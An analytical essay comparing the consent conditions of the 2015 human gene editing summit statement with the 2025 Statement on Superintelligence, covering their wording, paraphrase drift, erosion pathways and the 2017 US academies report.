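# The 2015 gene editing consensus clause and the 2025 superintelligence statement: how their consent conditions compare

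## What the two statements say and who issued them

In two public statements issued ten years apart, neither of them legally binding, groups of prominent people called for holding back a technology until both the science and the public were ready for it. The December 2015 statement concerns germline editing, which means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that the resulting child and its descendants carry the change. The October 2025 statement concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that can far outperform every human at nearly every mental task.

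### Germline editing and the 2015 summit

Most gene editing in medicine concerns somatic cells, whose DNA a patient does not pass on. Editing a patient's blood cells to treat sickle-cell disease puts only that patient at risk. Editing an early embryo, which is a form of germline editing, can change every cell of the child, and the child can pass the change on to their own children. US regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment of somatic cells in December 2023, but no country has endorsed a clinical trial of germline editing, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025).

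CRISPR–Cas9 made the question urgent. Researchers adapted this tool from a bacterial defence against viruses. A short piece of guide RNA leads the Cas9 protein to a matching stretch of DNA, which Cas9 cuts. The cell then repairs the break, either crudely, leaving small errors, or by copying a template that the researcher can supply. In April 2015, Liang, Xu and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou reported the first use of CRISPR–Cas9 on human embryos in *CRISPR/Cas9-mediated gene editing in human tripronuclear zygotes*. They used embryos that fertility clinics discard because two sperm have entered one egg, and which cannot develop normally. They targeted the gene behind β-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. Cas9 cut the gene in 28 of the 54 embryos they could analyse, and only four of those 28 clearly carried the repair from the supplied template. They also found cuts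 in the wrong places, and embryos whose cells carried different edits. They thought that clinical applications "may be premature at this stage".

Other biologists knew the paper was coming. In March 2015, before the summit met, David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate, and 17 others published a letter on the subject in *Science*. Accounts differ on how firm the letter was. *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats genome-editing* describes it as a call for a temporary, self-imposed moratorium. Xconomy's *Gene Edit Summit Leaders Stop Shy Of Call To Ban Germline Changes*, a news report from the end of that year, says Baltimore's group avoided calling for a ban or pause and chose to "strongly discourage" clinical attempts.

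Four academies hosted the three-day summit in Washington in December 2015: the US National Academy of Sciences, the US National Academy of Medicine, Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. On 3 December Baltimore, who chaired the organising committee, read out its statement. The text, in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), has four conclusions. Laboratory research, including research on embryos, should go ahead as long as nobody uses the edited cells to start a pregnancy. Regulators can handle somatic treatments under the existing rules for gene therapy. Germline editing in patients has to wait, and the academies should set up a permanent international forum to keep discussing it.

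The committee wrote that it would be "irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use" of germline editing until two conditions were met. First, the "relevant safety and efficacy issues" had to be resolved by weighing risks against possible benefits and alternatives. Second, there had to be "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application", which is the 2015 clause. The committee also wanted regulatory oversight. It judged that no proposed use yet qualified, and it asked for the matter to be "revisited on a regular basis".

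According to a footnote, "clinical use" covers clinical research as well as therapy. The clause therefore applies to a first experimental pregnancy as well as to routine treatment, but not to laboratory work. An audience member asked Baltimore whether the Guangzhou embryo experiment conformed to the statement. Xconomy reported that he said it did, because the researchers had followed Chinese norms and guidelines.

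Twelve people signed the text. Six worked in the United States, two in Britain, two in China, one in Canada and one in Germany. Ten were biologists or physicians. The other two were Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics, and Françoise Baylis, a philosopher and bioethicist who became one of the clause's most persistent defenders. The committee wanted its proposed forum to include patients, people with disabilities, faith leaders and members of the public, but judging by the printed affiliations, none of its own members served in any of those roles. Families affected by genetic disease did speak at the summit, and some wanted scientists to hurry. Xconomy reported that one parent who had lost a newborn to such a disease urged the researchers to "just frickin' do it".

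The statement was not binding on anyone. The committee was "speaking for itself", as Zou and colleagues put it. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human gene editing is a social and political matter* pointed out at the time that the organisers had not designed the summit to produce consensus among those attending. The same day, the presidents of the four academies thanked the committee for a "thoughtful concluding statement" and offered to establish the forum (Royal Society, *International Gene Editing Summit*, 2015). They did not adopt the conditions as a rule for their own members or anyone else. The committee had already acknowledged that each nation "ultimately has the authority to regulate activities under its jurisdiction".

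The committee mentioned that many nations had binding bans or restrictions. The best known international rule is Article 13 of the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, a treaty on human rights and biomedicine. Baylis, writing in Issues in Science and Technology's *Human Genome Editing*, calls the convention the first legally binding international text of its kind. The 2015 clause was a professional norm without legal force, and it depended on scientists choosing to respect it.

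### The Future of Life Institute and the 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute is a US nonprofit, founded in 2014, that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. Before it tried setting conditions, it published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a March 2023 letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. It gathered 31,810 signatures. O'Brien (2025) recalled in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* that none of the major companies complied, and that Elon Musk, the letter's most prominent signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time.

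The 2023 letter argued that society had already "hit pause" on other dangerous technologies, and a footnote listed human germline modification as an example, alongside human cloning, gain-of-function research and eugenics. The scientist He Jiankui had already broken the germline pause, announcing the birth of edited twins more than four years before the letter.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, is 30 words long and drops the six-month limit in the institute's earlier text. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions for lifting it. The first is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The second is "strong public buy-in". In a preamble, the institute describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all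 cognitive tasks", and lists the harms people fear from it, ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to human extinction. The institute says the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

The main news on launch day was the range of people who had signed. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on AI, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right also signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Other signatories were the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute's launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders,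 Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; now dated March 2026 on the institute's website), also lists two evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope on AI. It gives the headline results of a US poll the institute commissioned to go with the statement.

The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign the statement. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told O'Brien that he had written to the chief executives of all the major US developers but had not expected them to sign. According to the institute's newsletter, some researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did sign.

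How many people signed depends on the day and on the page:

- On 22 October 2025, AFP counted more than 700 in SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and Fortune (2025) more than 1,000. By that evening the institute was advertising over 15,000.
- In late October 2025 the Center for AI Safety, another US nonprofit, put the number at over 50,000.
- In its October 2025 newsletter, the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, the institute wrote "almost 65,000" under a headline that claims slightly more.
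- In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute showed 134,015 in its list of open letters, and the same number in August.
- In July 2026 the counter on the statement's own site stood at 71,390, of which 5,000 came from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

The early counts differ because signatures grew over a busy few days. The 2026 figures are harder to reconcile, because the institute showed the larger number both before and after the smaller one. The figure of about 71,000 seems more reliable, since it fits the pace of the earlier counts and comes with a partial breakdown. Neither figure is directly comparable to the twelve names of 2015, because that committee wrote its own text after three days of discussion, while the other signatories in 2025 could only accept or decline a text the institute had written.

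Neither statement is binding, and supporters of the 2025 one disagree about how strong it is. Baltimore's committee deliberately avoided the words "ban" and "moratorium" in the gene editing statement. The institute chose "prohibition" for the 2025 statement, but Russell, one of its best-known signatories, then explained that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, places it between two letters of 2023. He finds it more prescriptive than the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, which asked for no particular action. Unlike the pause letter, it leaves companies free to keep building ordinary AI.

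The policy writer Dean Ball objected that the 2025 statement gives no details of how a moratorium would work and that enforcing one would be very difficult, the Center for AI Safety reported. The blogger Scott Alexander answered that a public consensus is what motivates people to work out the details. Both arguments have merit, and both apply nearly as well to the 2015 statement. However, Baltimore's committee asked named institutions to set up a forum where the details could be settled, while the institute's 30-word statement doesn't assign that task to anyone.

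### Events from 2015 to 2026

Where no other source appears, the gene editing entries follow Zou and colleagues.

- 3 December 2015: The organisers of the Washington summit issue the statement that contains the 2015 clause.
- February 2017: A committee of the two US academies concludes that germline trials should be permitted under strict criteria, an "about-face" in the eyes of Baylis (2017), in *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus*.
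- 25 November 2018: He Jiankui announces on YouTube the birth of twin girls whose genomes he edited, an event that *Making sense of it all* reviews in detail.
- November 2018: Days later, in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), the organisers of the Hong Kong summit call for a "translational pathway", a planned sequence of steps from laboratory research to first use in patients.
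- 2019: Eric Lander, a member of the 2015 committee, and other scientists call in *Nature* for a moratorium. In December a Chinese court sentences He to three years in prison.
- 2020: An international commission convened by the US academies and the Royal Society publishes 11 recommendations on moving germline editing towards the clinic.
- May 2021: The International Society for Stem Cell Research moves heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted".
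- May 2024: South Africa's health department issues guidelines more encouraging than those of other countries, which sets off the dispute told in *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law*.
- 22 October 2025: The Future of Life Institute releases the Statement on Superintelligence.
- 4 March 2026: A left-right coalition launches the Pro-Human AI Declaration, announced by Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. The text in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* keeps both conditions but has "can be done safely" where the 2025 statement has "will".
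- 24 September 2026: Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomes calls for pacing, which means deliberately controlling how fast AI capabilities advance.
- 28 September 2026: Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*, responds to a joint call by heads of state for control of frontier AI, and asks for limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI.

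The two statements are compared here because both make permission depend on experts and the public, and the older one now has eleven years of history. Scientists, academies and lawmakers have had to decide what the 2015 clause required of them, and one researcher made that decision on his own. In Baylis's view, the academies abandoned a commitment in 2017. A more sympathetic reader can reply that the 2015 committee had asked for regular review as knowledge advanced and views changed, so some revision was planned from the start.

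## The two sets of conditions compared phrase by phrase

The exact words of each text determine how much revision it allows. The table pairs the germline passages of the 2015 statement, as the National Academies published it, with the 30-word statement the Future of Life Institute released in 2025.

| | 2015, germline editing | 2025, superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Force | "irresponsible to proceed" | "a prohibition", "not lifted before" the conditions hold |
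| Object | "any clinical use"; no pregnancies from edited embryos; laboratory research encouraged | "the development of superintelligence"; no line between research and development |
| Safety | Safety and efficacy issues "resolved" by balancing risks, benefits and alternatives | "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" |
| The public | "broad societal consensus" about "the proposed application" | "strong public buy-in" |
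| Extras | Regulatory oversight, regular review, an international forum | None |
| Left open | Threshold, certifier, whose society | Threshold, certifier, whose public |

### Force and object

The 2015 committee urged restraint by calling it "irresponsible" to go ahead, a moral judgment backed only by the disapproval of colleagues. The institute wants a legal prohibition, which has no effect until a government enacts it, but which courts and regulators can then enforce.

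Later writers have sometimes made the 2015 wording stronger than it was. In their 2025 summary of it, Zou and colleagues wrote that heritable editing "should be prohibited at present". The German Ethics Council, in *Germline intervention in the human embryo* (2017), pointed out that the organisers had announced no moratorium, though some had expected one. Brokowski (2018), in *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, coded the positions of 61 ethics statements from around the world and recorded the summit's as finding germline editing impermissible for the time being, but not as expressly calling for a moratorium.

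The act the 2015 conditions restrict is easy to observe, because they draw the line at pregnancy, when a clinic transfers an edited embryo to a womb. But people could still argue about whether the conditions covered a related technique, nuclear genome transfer, in which doctors combine the parents' nuclear DNA with another woman's healthy mitochondria. This makes a heritable change without editing a gene. Britain legalised it in 2015, and a child conceived this way was born in Mexico in 2016. Baylis, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the British move as breaking ranks on an agreed rule against starting pregnancies with genetically manipulated embryos. A defender of the move could reply that the committee's conditions covered only editing.

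It is much harder to tell whether a project crosses the line set by the 2025 statement. The preamble defines superintelligence by what a finished system can do, but the prohibition covers development, which happens before anyone can measure those abilities. A company could sincerely but wrongly believe that the model it was training would fall short of the definition.

Informed readers already disagree about how much present work the 2025 text would stop. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, takes it to rule out any action with a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence. He adds that the statement's loudest critics think superintelligence is years away, and that if they are right, a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development until then. Dean Ball, whose objections Mowshowitz quotes, could not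 see how existing research would continue. Max Tegmark answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour rules are far easier to implement. Tegmark's analogy supports campaigning for a ban before its terms are defined, but inspectors would need those definitions to enforce it.

The two cases also differ in how researchers could gather the evidence. Biologists can learn a good deal about the safety of an edit from embryos that will never become children. Superintelligence has no equivalent stage, because a completed system, even in a laboratory, is already what the institute wants prohibited. Researchers can study weaker systems, but scientists would have to agree, among other things, on whether the findings apply to superintelligence.

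*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) draws a partly visible line. Besides its clause on superintelligence, it rules out designs that let a system copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors could look for at least some of those features before a system is finished.

### "Resolved", "can" and "will"

The 2015 safety condition covers efficacy as well as safety, and it requires balancing risks against benefits and alternatives. A perfectly accurate edit could therefore fail the condition if the parents had another way to avoid the disease. Many parents do, because clinics can already test embryos and transfer an unaffected one, an alternative the German Ethics Council mentions. The committee did not say who must be satisfied that the safety and efficacy issues are resolved.

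The 2025 scientific condition requires scientists to agree on a forecast, that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". It doesn't mention benefits or alternatives. On a literal reading, the prospect of curing cancer would not help meet this condition, though it might well sway the public. Control is a separate requirement from safety, since a system could do no harm for years while nobody was able to stop it.

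"Will" is a stronger condition than "can". Superintelligence can be built safely if a workable method exists, but it will be built safely only if the people who build it use such a method. Suppose specialists agree that a method works, and four companies are close to building superintelligence. If each has an independent 80% chance of using the method, the chance that all four use it is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. In that case, "can" is true but "will" is more likely false than true. A technical demonstration might establish "can", but to establish "will", scientists would also need evidence about competition between companies, security against theft, inspections and penalties.

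This strictness makes scientific consensus depend on a partly political forecast, and computer scientists have no special insight into whether companies will obey rules. A critic could fairly say that no scientific body should certify such a forecast. On the other hand, aviation regulators judge an airline's maintenance as well as the design of its aircraft, and few people would want them to stop at the design. "Will" seems the better word, because the institute says it is worried about companies rushing as well as about a gap in theory.

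### From societal consensus to public buy-in

Under the 2015 clause, society has to consider each "proposed application" separately. The committee's examples ranged from avoiding severe inherited disease to enhancing human capabilities. A country could accept the correction of β-thalassaemia while refusing edits for height. The 2025 public condition applies to superintelligence as a whole, so people cannot approve it for medicine and refuse it for war. This may be unavoidable, because a system that outperforms everyone at essentially everything has no single application.

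"Consensus" is also a stricter condition than "buy-in". In Baylis's view, it means neither unanimity nor majority rule. She borrowed examples from the philosopher John Beatty, including discussions that end when opponents no longer think their view is worth pressing, and Quaker meetings that find a shared direction without everyone fully agreeing. She asked how anyone would recognise societal consensus, and admitted in 2017 that she had no complete answer.

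"Buy-in" is a business term, usually for people's support for a plan someone else drew up. Companies can try to win it by persuasion. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the 2025 statement, remembers hearing there that "we need to sell the public on AGI", meaning AI of roughly human ability, or people would not let the company build it. Support won by a sales campaign could plausibly count as buy-in, but it would be harder to call it a consensus.

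The 2015 clause required consensus from society but not from experts, whereas the 2025 statement calls for consensus from experts and buy-in from everyone else. Gene editing went through a similar change a few weeks after the 2018 summit, when, by Baylis's account in Issues in Science and Technology, the presidents of three academies dropped societal consensus and called for broad scientific consensus instead. The 2025 change is milder because the statement keeps a separate public condition, which agreement among scientists cannot satisfy.

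There is a case for the weaker word. Alta Charo, who co-chaired the academies' 2017 committee, asked whether a global consensus would be calculated by majority, polling or voting, and called it "simply impossible". Carolyn Riley Chapman, a bioethicist at New York University, argued in The Hastings Center's *Pursue Public Engagement, but Don’t Expect ‘Broad Societal Consensus’* that people who give embryos the moral status of persons will never agree with those who don't. Baylis replied to Chapman with two examples of consensus societies had reached: the 14-day limit on embryo research and the rejection of reproductive cloning. If Chapman is right, the institute was wise to avoid the word, since an impossible condition gives people an excuse to discard it, but if Baylis is right, the institute could have asked for consensus.

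The 2015 committee was unusual in demanding consensus. In Brokowski's table, 48 of the 61 statements encourage public input, but only five encourage societal consensus. The California Institute for Regenerative Medicine expressly rejected it.

### What only the 2015 text contains, and what both leave out

The regulatory oversight that the 2015 committee wanted is in practice a third condition. A later committee could use the regular review to tighten the conditions or drop one. The international forum mattered more to the 2015 clause, because it would have given people somewhere to work towards a consensus and perhaps to notice when they had one.

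The 2025 statement is only 30 words long and, unsurprisingly, has no equivalent of these provisions. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* supplies one of them. It calls for "pre-development review and independent oversight" of highly autonomous systems that are not obviously controllable, with real authority to prohibit them. It is unclear how firmly this binds the endorsers, who agree only with "the spirit" of the declaration's principles, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy.

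Neither group set a threshold, such as a share of scientists or voters, or named a person or body entitled to declare that a condition has been met. Baylis, replying to Chapman on The Hastings Center's site, called both 2015 conditions "subjective threshold concepts". She wrote that someone will eventually have to defend the claims that an intervention is safe enough and that the societal debate is settled. The German Ethics Council listed which institution should decide among the questions it wanted answered before anyone created further precedents.

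The 2015 committee also didn't make clear whose society it meant. It wrote that the human genome "is shared among all nations" and cited the bans in many nations as one reason the criteria were unmet. Both remarks suggest that it meant a worldwide consensus, but it also recognised each nation's authority over its own territory. The scientists who called for a moratorium in 2019 asked for consensus only "in the nation" that wanted to proceed. The institute's phrase "public buy-in" doesn't specify a country either.

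### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Both texts set necessary conditions for going ahead. In each, proceeding is acceptable only if a safety condition and a condition about society or the public are both met. Neither text states that meeting both conditions would be sufficient.

Someone who hears "I won't pay until you deliver" expects to be paid on delivery, although the speaker hasn't strictly promised that. The 2015 phrase "unless and until" similarly suggests that the work may proceed once the conditions are met. The 2025 phrase "not lifted before" suggests this less strongly, because somebody still has to decide to lift the prohibition.

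By 2017 the inference was appearing in policy. When the two US academies published their report that February, the German Ethics Council noticed a "subtle but, at the same time, important shift" from "not allowed as long as the risks have not been clarified" to "allowed if the risks can be assessed more reliably". Under the old position, opponents could still raise a new objection after the risks were clear, for example that only the rich would benefit. Under the new one, an applicant who meets the listed criteria has a claim to permission, and the burden falls on whoever objects.

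Geuverink, Houtman and colleagues (2024), in *The need to set explicit goals for human germline gene editing*, see the same shift across the international reports published since 2015. The call for societal consensus had left room to ask whether anyone should use germline editing at all, but the reports have largely replaced that question with discussion of the conditions for acceptable use.

The drift isn't necessarily an abuse, because regulators eventually have to tell applicants what would earn them permission, and they can't do that with a list of necessary conditions alone. The German council had a stronger complaint about timing, since the Washington summit had called for a wide public debate and the academies moved to conditional permission before one had taken place.

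### A worked example

An invented case shows how much the two texts leave undecided. In a survey, 80% of specialists say they are satisfied about safety. In country A, with 100 million people, 58% approve of going ahead, while in country B, with 300 million, 40% approve and 60% oppose it.

Suppose the proposal is to correct the β-thalassaemia gene in embryos, under the 2015 conditions. The survey's 80% majority doesn't settle whether the safety condition is met, because the committee wanted the issues resolved rather than put to a vote. If the dissenting 20% have found unexplained cuts in the wrong places, the condition fails despite the majority. If they are repeating an objection that others have already answered, it may hold. The text contains no rule for telling these cases apart.

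On the 2015 clause, Baylis denies that a majority such as country A's 58% is enough. She would want to know whether the other 42% are prepared to let the decision stand, which approval polls rarely measure. Country B's opposition is irrelevant if the relevant society is the one where the clinic operates, but it looks decisive if that society is everyone who shares the human genome. Pooling the two countries gives 58 million plus 120 million in favour, or 178 million out of 400 million, which is a minority of 44.5%.

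Suppose 80% of specialists support a proposal to build superintelligence. The 2025 statement sets no threshold for "broad" consensus, so 80% may or may not qualify. If the specialists agreed only that superintelligence *can* be built safely, not that it *will* be, their agreement doesn't meet the scientific condition. It's also unclear whether AI company employees count as specialists, since they know the systems best but have the most to gain.

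Whether 58% is "strong" buy-in is just as unclear. If half of those people approve only somewhat, then 29% of the country approves strongly. Country B has a better claim to be heard than it did over gene editing, because an edited gene takes generations to spread, while an uncontrolled superintelligence could threaten B at once. But the institute's wording doesn't require B's consent. It also doesn't require country A to restore the prohibition if approval there falls to 45% a year after the government lifts it, whereas the 2015 committee at least asked for regular review.

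Even if all of these questions have favourable answers, Country A's government could still refuse in either case without contradicting either text.

### How paraphrase changes the 2025 wording

The rewording began with the institute's own launch release, in which Hardin described a prohibition lasting "until the technology is reliably safe and controllable, and has public buy-in". This version omits scientists, so the condition depends on whether the technology is safe and controllable rather than on whether experts agree that it is. It also omits the word "strong" before "public buy-in". The release defines superintelligence as AI that beats all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, rather than the preamble's "essentially all", which would cover more systems. Hardin did quote the full statement later in the release.

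News reports shortened it again. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, left both scientific consensus and the public out of her opening sentence and quoted the two conditions later. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) opened by describing a ban "until that technology can be deployed safely", and its second paragraph quoted the scientific condition without the public one. The change to "deployed" matters most here, because a company could build a superintelligence and keep it in-house without breaking a ban on deployment.

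Some supporters loosen the wording too. *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, a February 2026 article by Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer and former minister, urges Britain to lead an international effort. Hunt wrote that the signatories wanted work "paused until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably". He kept the condition of strong public buy-in but dropped "broad" and changed "will" to "can". He also wrote twice of a prohibition "for the foreseeable future", which replaces the conditions with a vague length of time. The organisers of the 2018 gene editing summit had similarly called clinical use "irresponsible at this time" in the statement published by the National Academies.

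Besides using "can", the Pro-Human declaration has "until" where the 2025 statement has "not lifted before". Both changes weaken the text. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Susan Rice and Steve Bannon endorsed both versions, so they either missed the difference or thought it minor.

Polls related to these texts add further versions of the conditions. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the headline figure of 64% combines people who would wait until superhuman AI is "proven safe and controllable" with people who never want it. Neither answer includes public approval as a condition. For the declaration, the institute surveyed 1,004 likely US voters in February 2026, and 69% agreed with a conditional prohibition. The condition attached to that 69% is worded in three ways. On the declaration's main page,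 voters want superintelligence "prohibited until proven safe". In the highlights of the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), the condition is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely, and further down the same page it also includes "strong public support".

"Proven" is an especially unhelpful substitute because it turns a demanding condition into one that may be impossible to meet. Ball told Scott Alexander that he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply said never, and that his concern was "until proven safe", a phrase that isn't in the statement. Even Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and thinks the realistic goal is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

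People who knew the 2015 text well also restated it inaccurately or incompletely. After He Jiankui's announcement in 2018, the CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang cited it as covering "any germline editing", which would include the laboratory research it encouraged. Baltimore, who had read the original aloud, left out efficacy and the proposed application when he restated it.

Journalists have to shorten things, and none of these versions changes the official text. But the short versions still have consequences, since Ball argued against one and pollsters asked the public about others.

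### Erosion pathways

The comparison suggests seven erosion pathways, or ways a condition can lose force without anyone openly withdrawing it. None of them requires bad faith, and a defender could describe most of them as refinement.

1. Substitution. A body replaces the condition with something easier to deliver, such as expert criteria in place of societal consensus, or consultation in place of consent. "Buy-in" is more exposed to this than "consensus".
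2. Inversion. People treat necessary conditions as sufficient, so that meeting them creates a claim to proceed. "Not lifted before" offers some protection, which the declaration's "until" gives up.
3. Self-certification. Because nobody has named a certifier, a developer decides for himself that he has met the conditions. The two texts are equally open to this.
4. A change of question. Discussion moves from whether to proceed to how, or how fast, and the original question lapses without an answer.
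5. Choice of public. Whoever wants a particular answer picks the country, the group or the survey question that gives it, as the pooled figures in the worked example show.
6. Redefinition of the object. Developers or lawmakers draw the boundary so that the work in hand falls outside it. Pregnancy is hard to redefine, but "superintelligence" is not.
7. Loss in paraphrase. Shorter versions replace the original in news, polls and bills, and the words that go missing tend to be the demanding ones: "will", "broad", "strong" and the public.

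## The 2017 academies report: expert criteria in place of societal consensus

*Human Genome Editing: Science, Ethics, and Governance* is a well-documented example of substitution, the first of the seven erosion pathways. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and the US National Academy of Medicine published the report on 14 February 2017, fourteen months after the Washington summit. It recommended that regulators permit clinical trials of germline editing, but only if they met ten criteria, which did not include broad societal consensus.

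Baylis noted that most of the committee's members had not signed the 2015 statement. Alta Charo and Richard Hynes, a biologist at MIT, co-chaired the committee. *Reproductive genome editing and the U.S. National Academies Report* (Lowthorp and Darnovsky, 2017) reports that Hynes summed up the committee's position as "proceed with all due caution, but we don't prohibit germline".

### The ten criteria and the public's place in them

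The criteria allow an edit only if it prevents a serious disease or condition and there is no reasonable alternative. Scientists must have shown convincingly that the gene causes the disease or strongly predisposes people to it, and the edit must convert the gene to a version that is already common and associated with ordinary health. There must also be credible data on risks and benefits, rigorous oversight during the trial, and plans to follow the children and later generations. The remaining criteria call for as much transparency as patient privacy allows, safeguards against extending the technique to other uses, and continued reassessment of benefits and risks with "broad ongoing participation and input by the public".

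The committee did not think anyone could meet these criteria in 2017. It wanted much more research first, and it wrote that germline editing would not be permissible if the criteria proved impossible to meet.

In its chapter on public engagement, the committee called "extensive, inclusive, and meaningful public input" a necessary condition for moving forward, and recommended that public participation come before anyone considers a germline trial. It also denied that the purpose of engagement is to make people more accepting of a technology. But the criterion requires the public's input, not its consent, so officials could say they had met it even if they held a hundred hearings and every speaker opposed a trial.

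Opinion polls listed in the committee's report suggest how much that difference mattered. In a 2016 poll, only 26% of respondents thought it should be legal to change the genes of unborn babies to reduce their risk of serious diseases. In polls from 1986 and 1992, 84% had approved of scientists altering human cells to stop children inheriting a usually fatal disease. The questions differ too much for the results to show a fall in support. But the 2016 result could not have supported a claim of societal consensus in favour, and the committee's criteria did not require one.

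The committee quoted the 2015 clause in full and described the statement as a request for "a pause of some undefined duration". It then discussed statements by three other bodies and summarized all four: safety and efficacy were far from resolved, nobody should attempt germline editing yet, and none of the groups wanted a permanent prohibition. The summary leaves out societal consensus. In the report's introduction, the committee described the 2015 statement as a call for more research, further deliberation and continued public discourse, which replaces the requirement for consensus with a call for discussion. The committee did not adopt the clause in its conclusions on germline editing or explain there why it left the clause out.

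### The committee's reasons

The committee reasoned that trials could be permitted because germline editing might be the best or only acceptable option for some families. Embryo testing doesn't work in every case, and some parents object to discarding embryos. The committee wrote that trials call for caution, but that "caution does not mean they must be prohibited".

The committee expected disagreement, given the "pluralism of values in society", and looked for rules that it thought people could accept without sharing the same values. In the report's summary, it imagined three readers. One is persuaded by the benefits and sees the criteria as responsible science. Another has doubts, but finds the criteria strict enough to prevent the feared harms. The third opposes germline editing altogether, and concludes that the criteria are so strict that no trial will ever take place.

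American law also gave regulators no way to apply a test of societal consensus, though they could apply most of the ten criteria. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medical product is safe and effective enough. It has no authority to refuse one because many people find it immoral; only a legislature can ban a product on that ground.

The committee also worried that clinics and patients would go to jurisdictions with lax rules, and that governments hoping for medical tourism might lower their standards. Congress had barred the FDA from considering applications for germline trials, and the committee thought this ban would drive the technology abroad.

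The committee also had doubts about formal consensus. In Denmark's consensus conferences, a panel of 14 to 16 citizens studies a technology and writes a report for parliament. The committee admired the conferences' influence, but one weakness it listed was that the panel must agree on its report, so dissenting views are lost. This is a fair criticism of small panels, though Baylis meant something much looser by consensus.

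### Erosion or refinement

Three days after the report was published, Baylis (2017) wrote in *Human germline genome editing* that the committee had "jettisoned" the consensus condition "with nary a word". She also objected that the committee had narrowed the public's question. In 2015 the question was whether anyone should edit the germline at all, but she wrote that the public would now mainly discuss whether to extend editing from treating disease to enhancement.

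This is slightly unfair, because the committee also wanted public participation before germline trials for disease. But its wording largely supports her. The committee called for public discussion before any decision about "whether or how" to pursue trials for enhancement, but it had already concluded that trials to prevent disease could go ahead under certain conditions.

Baylis also doubted that society would agree with the committee that some couples' wish for a healthy child genetically related to both of them was a compelling reason. Such couples have other ways to form a family, and she did not see why their wish should settle a question that concerns everyone.

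Marcy Darnovsky made a similar complaint on the day the report came out. She directs the Center for Genetics and Society, a California group that opposes germline editing. In the center's *New Human Gene Editing Report is "Unsettling and Disappointing"*, she objected that the committee invited the public to discuss the details but not to take part in "deciding whether human germline modification is acceptable in the first place".

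Defenders of the criteria usually argue that regulators can apply them, whereas nobody can measure a consensus. Charo also thinks a global consensus is unattainable. The criteria are also stricter than the 2015 clause in one respect, because the committee ruled out enhancement for the time being, even if a majority wanted it. The clause would have allowed any use, including enhancement, once it was safe and society agreed.

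The criteria are less precise than this defence suggests. At the launch event, Leah Lowthorp of the Center for Genetics and Society asked whether a parent's moral objection to embryo testing would count as an "absence of reasonable alternatives". Lowthorp and Darnovsky report that Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist on the committee, said it would. Embryo testing can help nearly all couples at risk, so under this reading far more people could meet the first criterion than its wording suggests. The committee conceded that terms such as "reasonable alternatives" and "serious disease" are "necessarily vague", and left each society to interpret them. Scientists can also interpret vague criteria in their own favour, as He Jiankui did the following year.

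The criteria seem a legitimate refinement of the 2015 safety condition, which badly needed detail, but the critics have the better case on the societal condition. The committee quoted that condition without discussing it further. It could have argued openly that consensus was unattainable and proposed a weaker condition, roughly as Charo did later.

The three academy presidents went further in their December 2018 editorial, which called for "broad scientific consensus". In the Hastings Center's *Scientists Disagree About the Ethics and Governance of Human Germline Editing*, Baylis and Darnovsky accused the presidents of claiming the decision for "those scientists who agree with them". The presidents acknowledged that agreement should include society as a whole, but, as Baylis pointed out in *Issues in Science and Technology*, they meant agreement on how to proceed.

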